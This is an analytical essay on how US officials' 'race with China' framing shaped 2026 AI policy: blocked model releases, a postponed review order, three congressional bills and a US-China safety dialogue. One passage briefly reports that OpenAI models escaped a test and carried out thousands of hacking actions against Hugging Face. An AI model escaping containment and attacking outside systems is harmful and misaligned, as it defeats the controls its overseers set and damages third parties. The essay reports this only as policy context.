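In the same month that Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, his administration blocked the release of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over national security concerns. It did not restore access until several weeks later. OpenAI also said it would restrict the release of a new model at the administration's request. In May, when Trump was putting off the order for fear of slowing American companies, the White House was already preventing Anthropic from giving more companies access to the first Mythos.

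These interventions are hard to reconcile with the idea that race framing had made officials unwilling to delay an American product. They are easier to explain if officials took hacking seriously and disliked formal rules. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the system of informal access "opaque and essentially lawless". The system also lets a president be strict with companies he distrusts. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months, so the blocks may have been motivated more by that dispute than by caution.

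Trump came nearest to endorsing general controls after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. When a reporter asked about controls on 29 July, Trump answered, "We're looking at controls." He added that the government had to be "careful in both ways", because it didn't want to end up second to China, which he said had "virtually no controls". (China does have some, such as the mandatory security assessment that held up Baidu's chatbot.)

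Trump cited the lead over China when he put off the May order, when he said he was considering controls in July, and when he rejected new ones in September. Since he made the same argument each time, it can't by itself explain why his position changed. The things that did change were the latest incident, the people who had recently called him, and whether the demand for rules came from his own officials or from Amodei.

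Negotiations with China also continued through the months of race talk. Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, and the two governments then agreed to hold official talks on AI. By November, Bessent described a working dialogue on what he called "super intelligence". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue was meant to let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. Neither side promised to slow down, and Bessent warned that "our interests will not always coincide".

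The dialogue is modest, but it covers safety methods, which Rendall and colleagues think rivals have reason to share. The talks also weaken the claim that patriotic language makes cooperation with Beijing impossible to defend. How easy cooperation is to defend may depend on who is defending it. A Treasury secretary who says nothing matters more than beating China can propose an incident hotline, and hardly anyone will call him naive. But Bernie Sanders was accused of falling for Chinese propaganda after appearing with two Chinese scientists.

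In Congress, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement in mid-September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. Members kept writing bills anyway. By early December, Transformer counted three major proposals on the most advanced AI:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
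- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, which is stricter than the voluntary review that Trump had found too risky in May. None would override stronger state laws, which Trump had asked Congress to do in 2025. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, with a bill to ban superintelligence.

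None of these bills has become law, and any of them would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The race framing has not kept strict proposals out of Congress. It could still help keep them from passing, but company lobbying, a divided legislature and a president who dislikes regulation would also be partly responsible.

Some supporters of rules have adopted the race language that opponents use. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, chairs Humans First, the group that organised the May letter from Trump supporters. In September she asked for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

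### Effects on speech and on decisions

The September post is the best example of how the framing could discourage people from speaking about risk. In it, a president linked opposition to AI with China and treason and mentioned his criminal-law powers over the companies, while company leaders and researchers were warning about catastrophe. People could reasonably expect to suffer for speaking under those conditions. The renaming of the institutes may be a quieter example, in which officials changed their vocabulary but kept much of their programme. No one has counted the people who stayed silent in either case or asked them why.

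The May postponement is the most useful case for judging whether the framing affected policy decisions. Trump himself explained that day why he was postponing a text he had been ready to sign, and he did not deny that the risk from new models was real. The December order against state laws is the next most useful, though Trump had wanted that outcome for months. SB 1047 and the repeal of Biden's order add very little, because Newsom gave different reasons for his veto and Trump's party had promised the repeal half a year before DeepSeek became a topic in Washington.

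None of the six shows that the framing made an official think AI was safer. Trump said in September that critics were warning of things that "won't happen", but he may already have believed that.

The May case could become much clearer if the White House released the drafts its lawyers wrote between 21 May and 2 June. If they only cut the 90-day window to 30 days, that would suggest Trump really was worried about losing time. If they changed only the agencies in charge, the quarrel between departments would look more important than concern about China. If they changed nothing significant, the phone calls or the empty chairs would be a more likely explanation.
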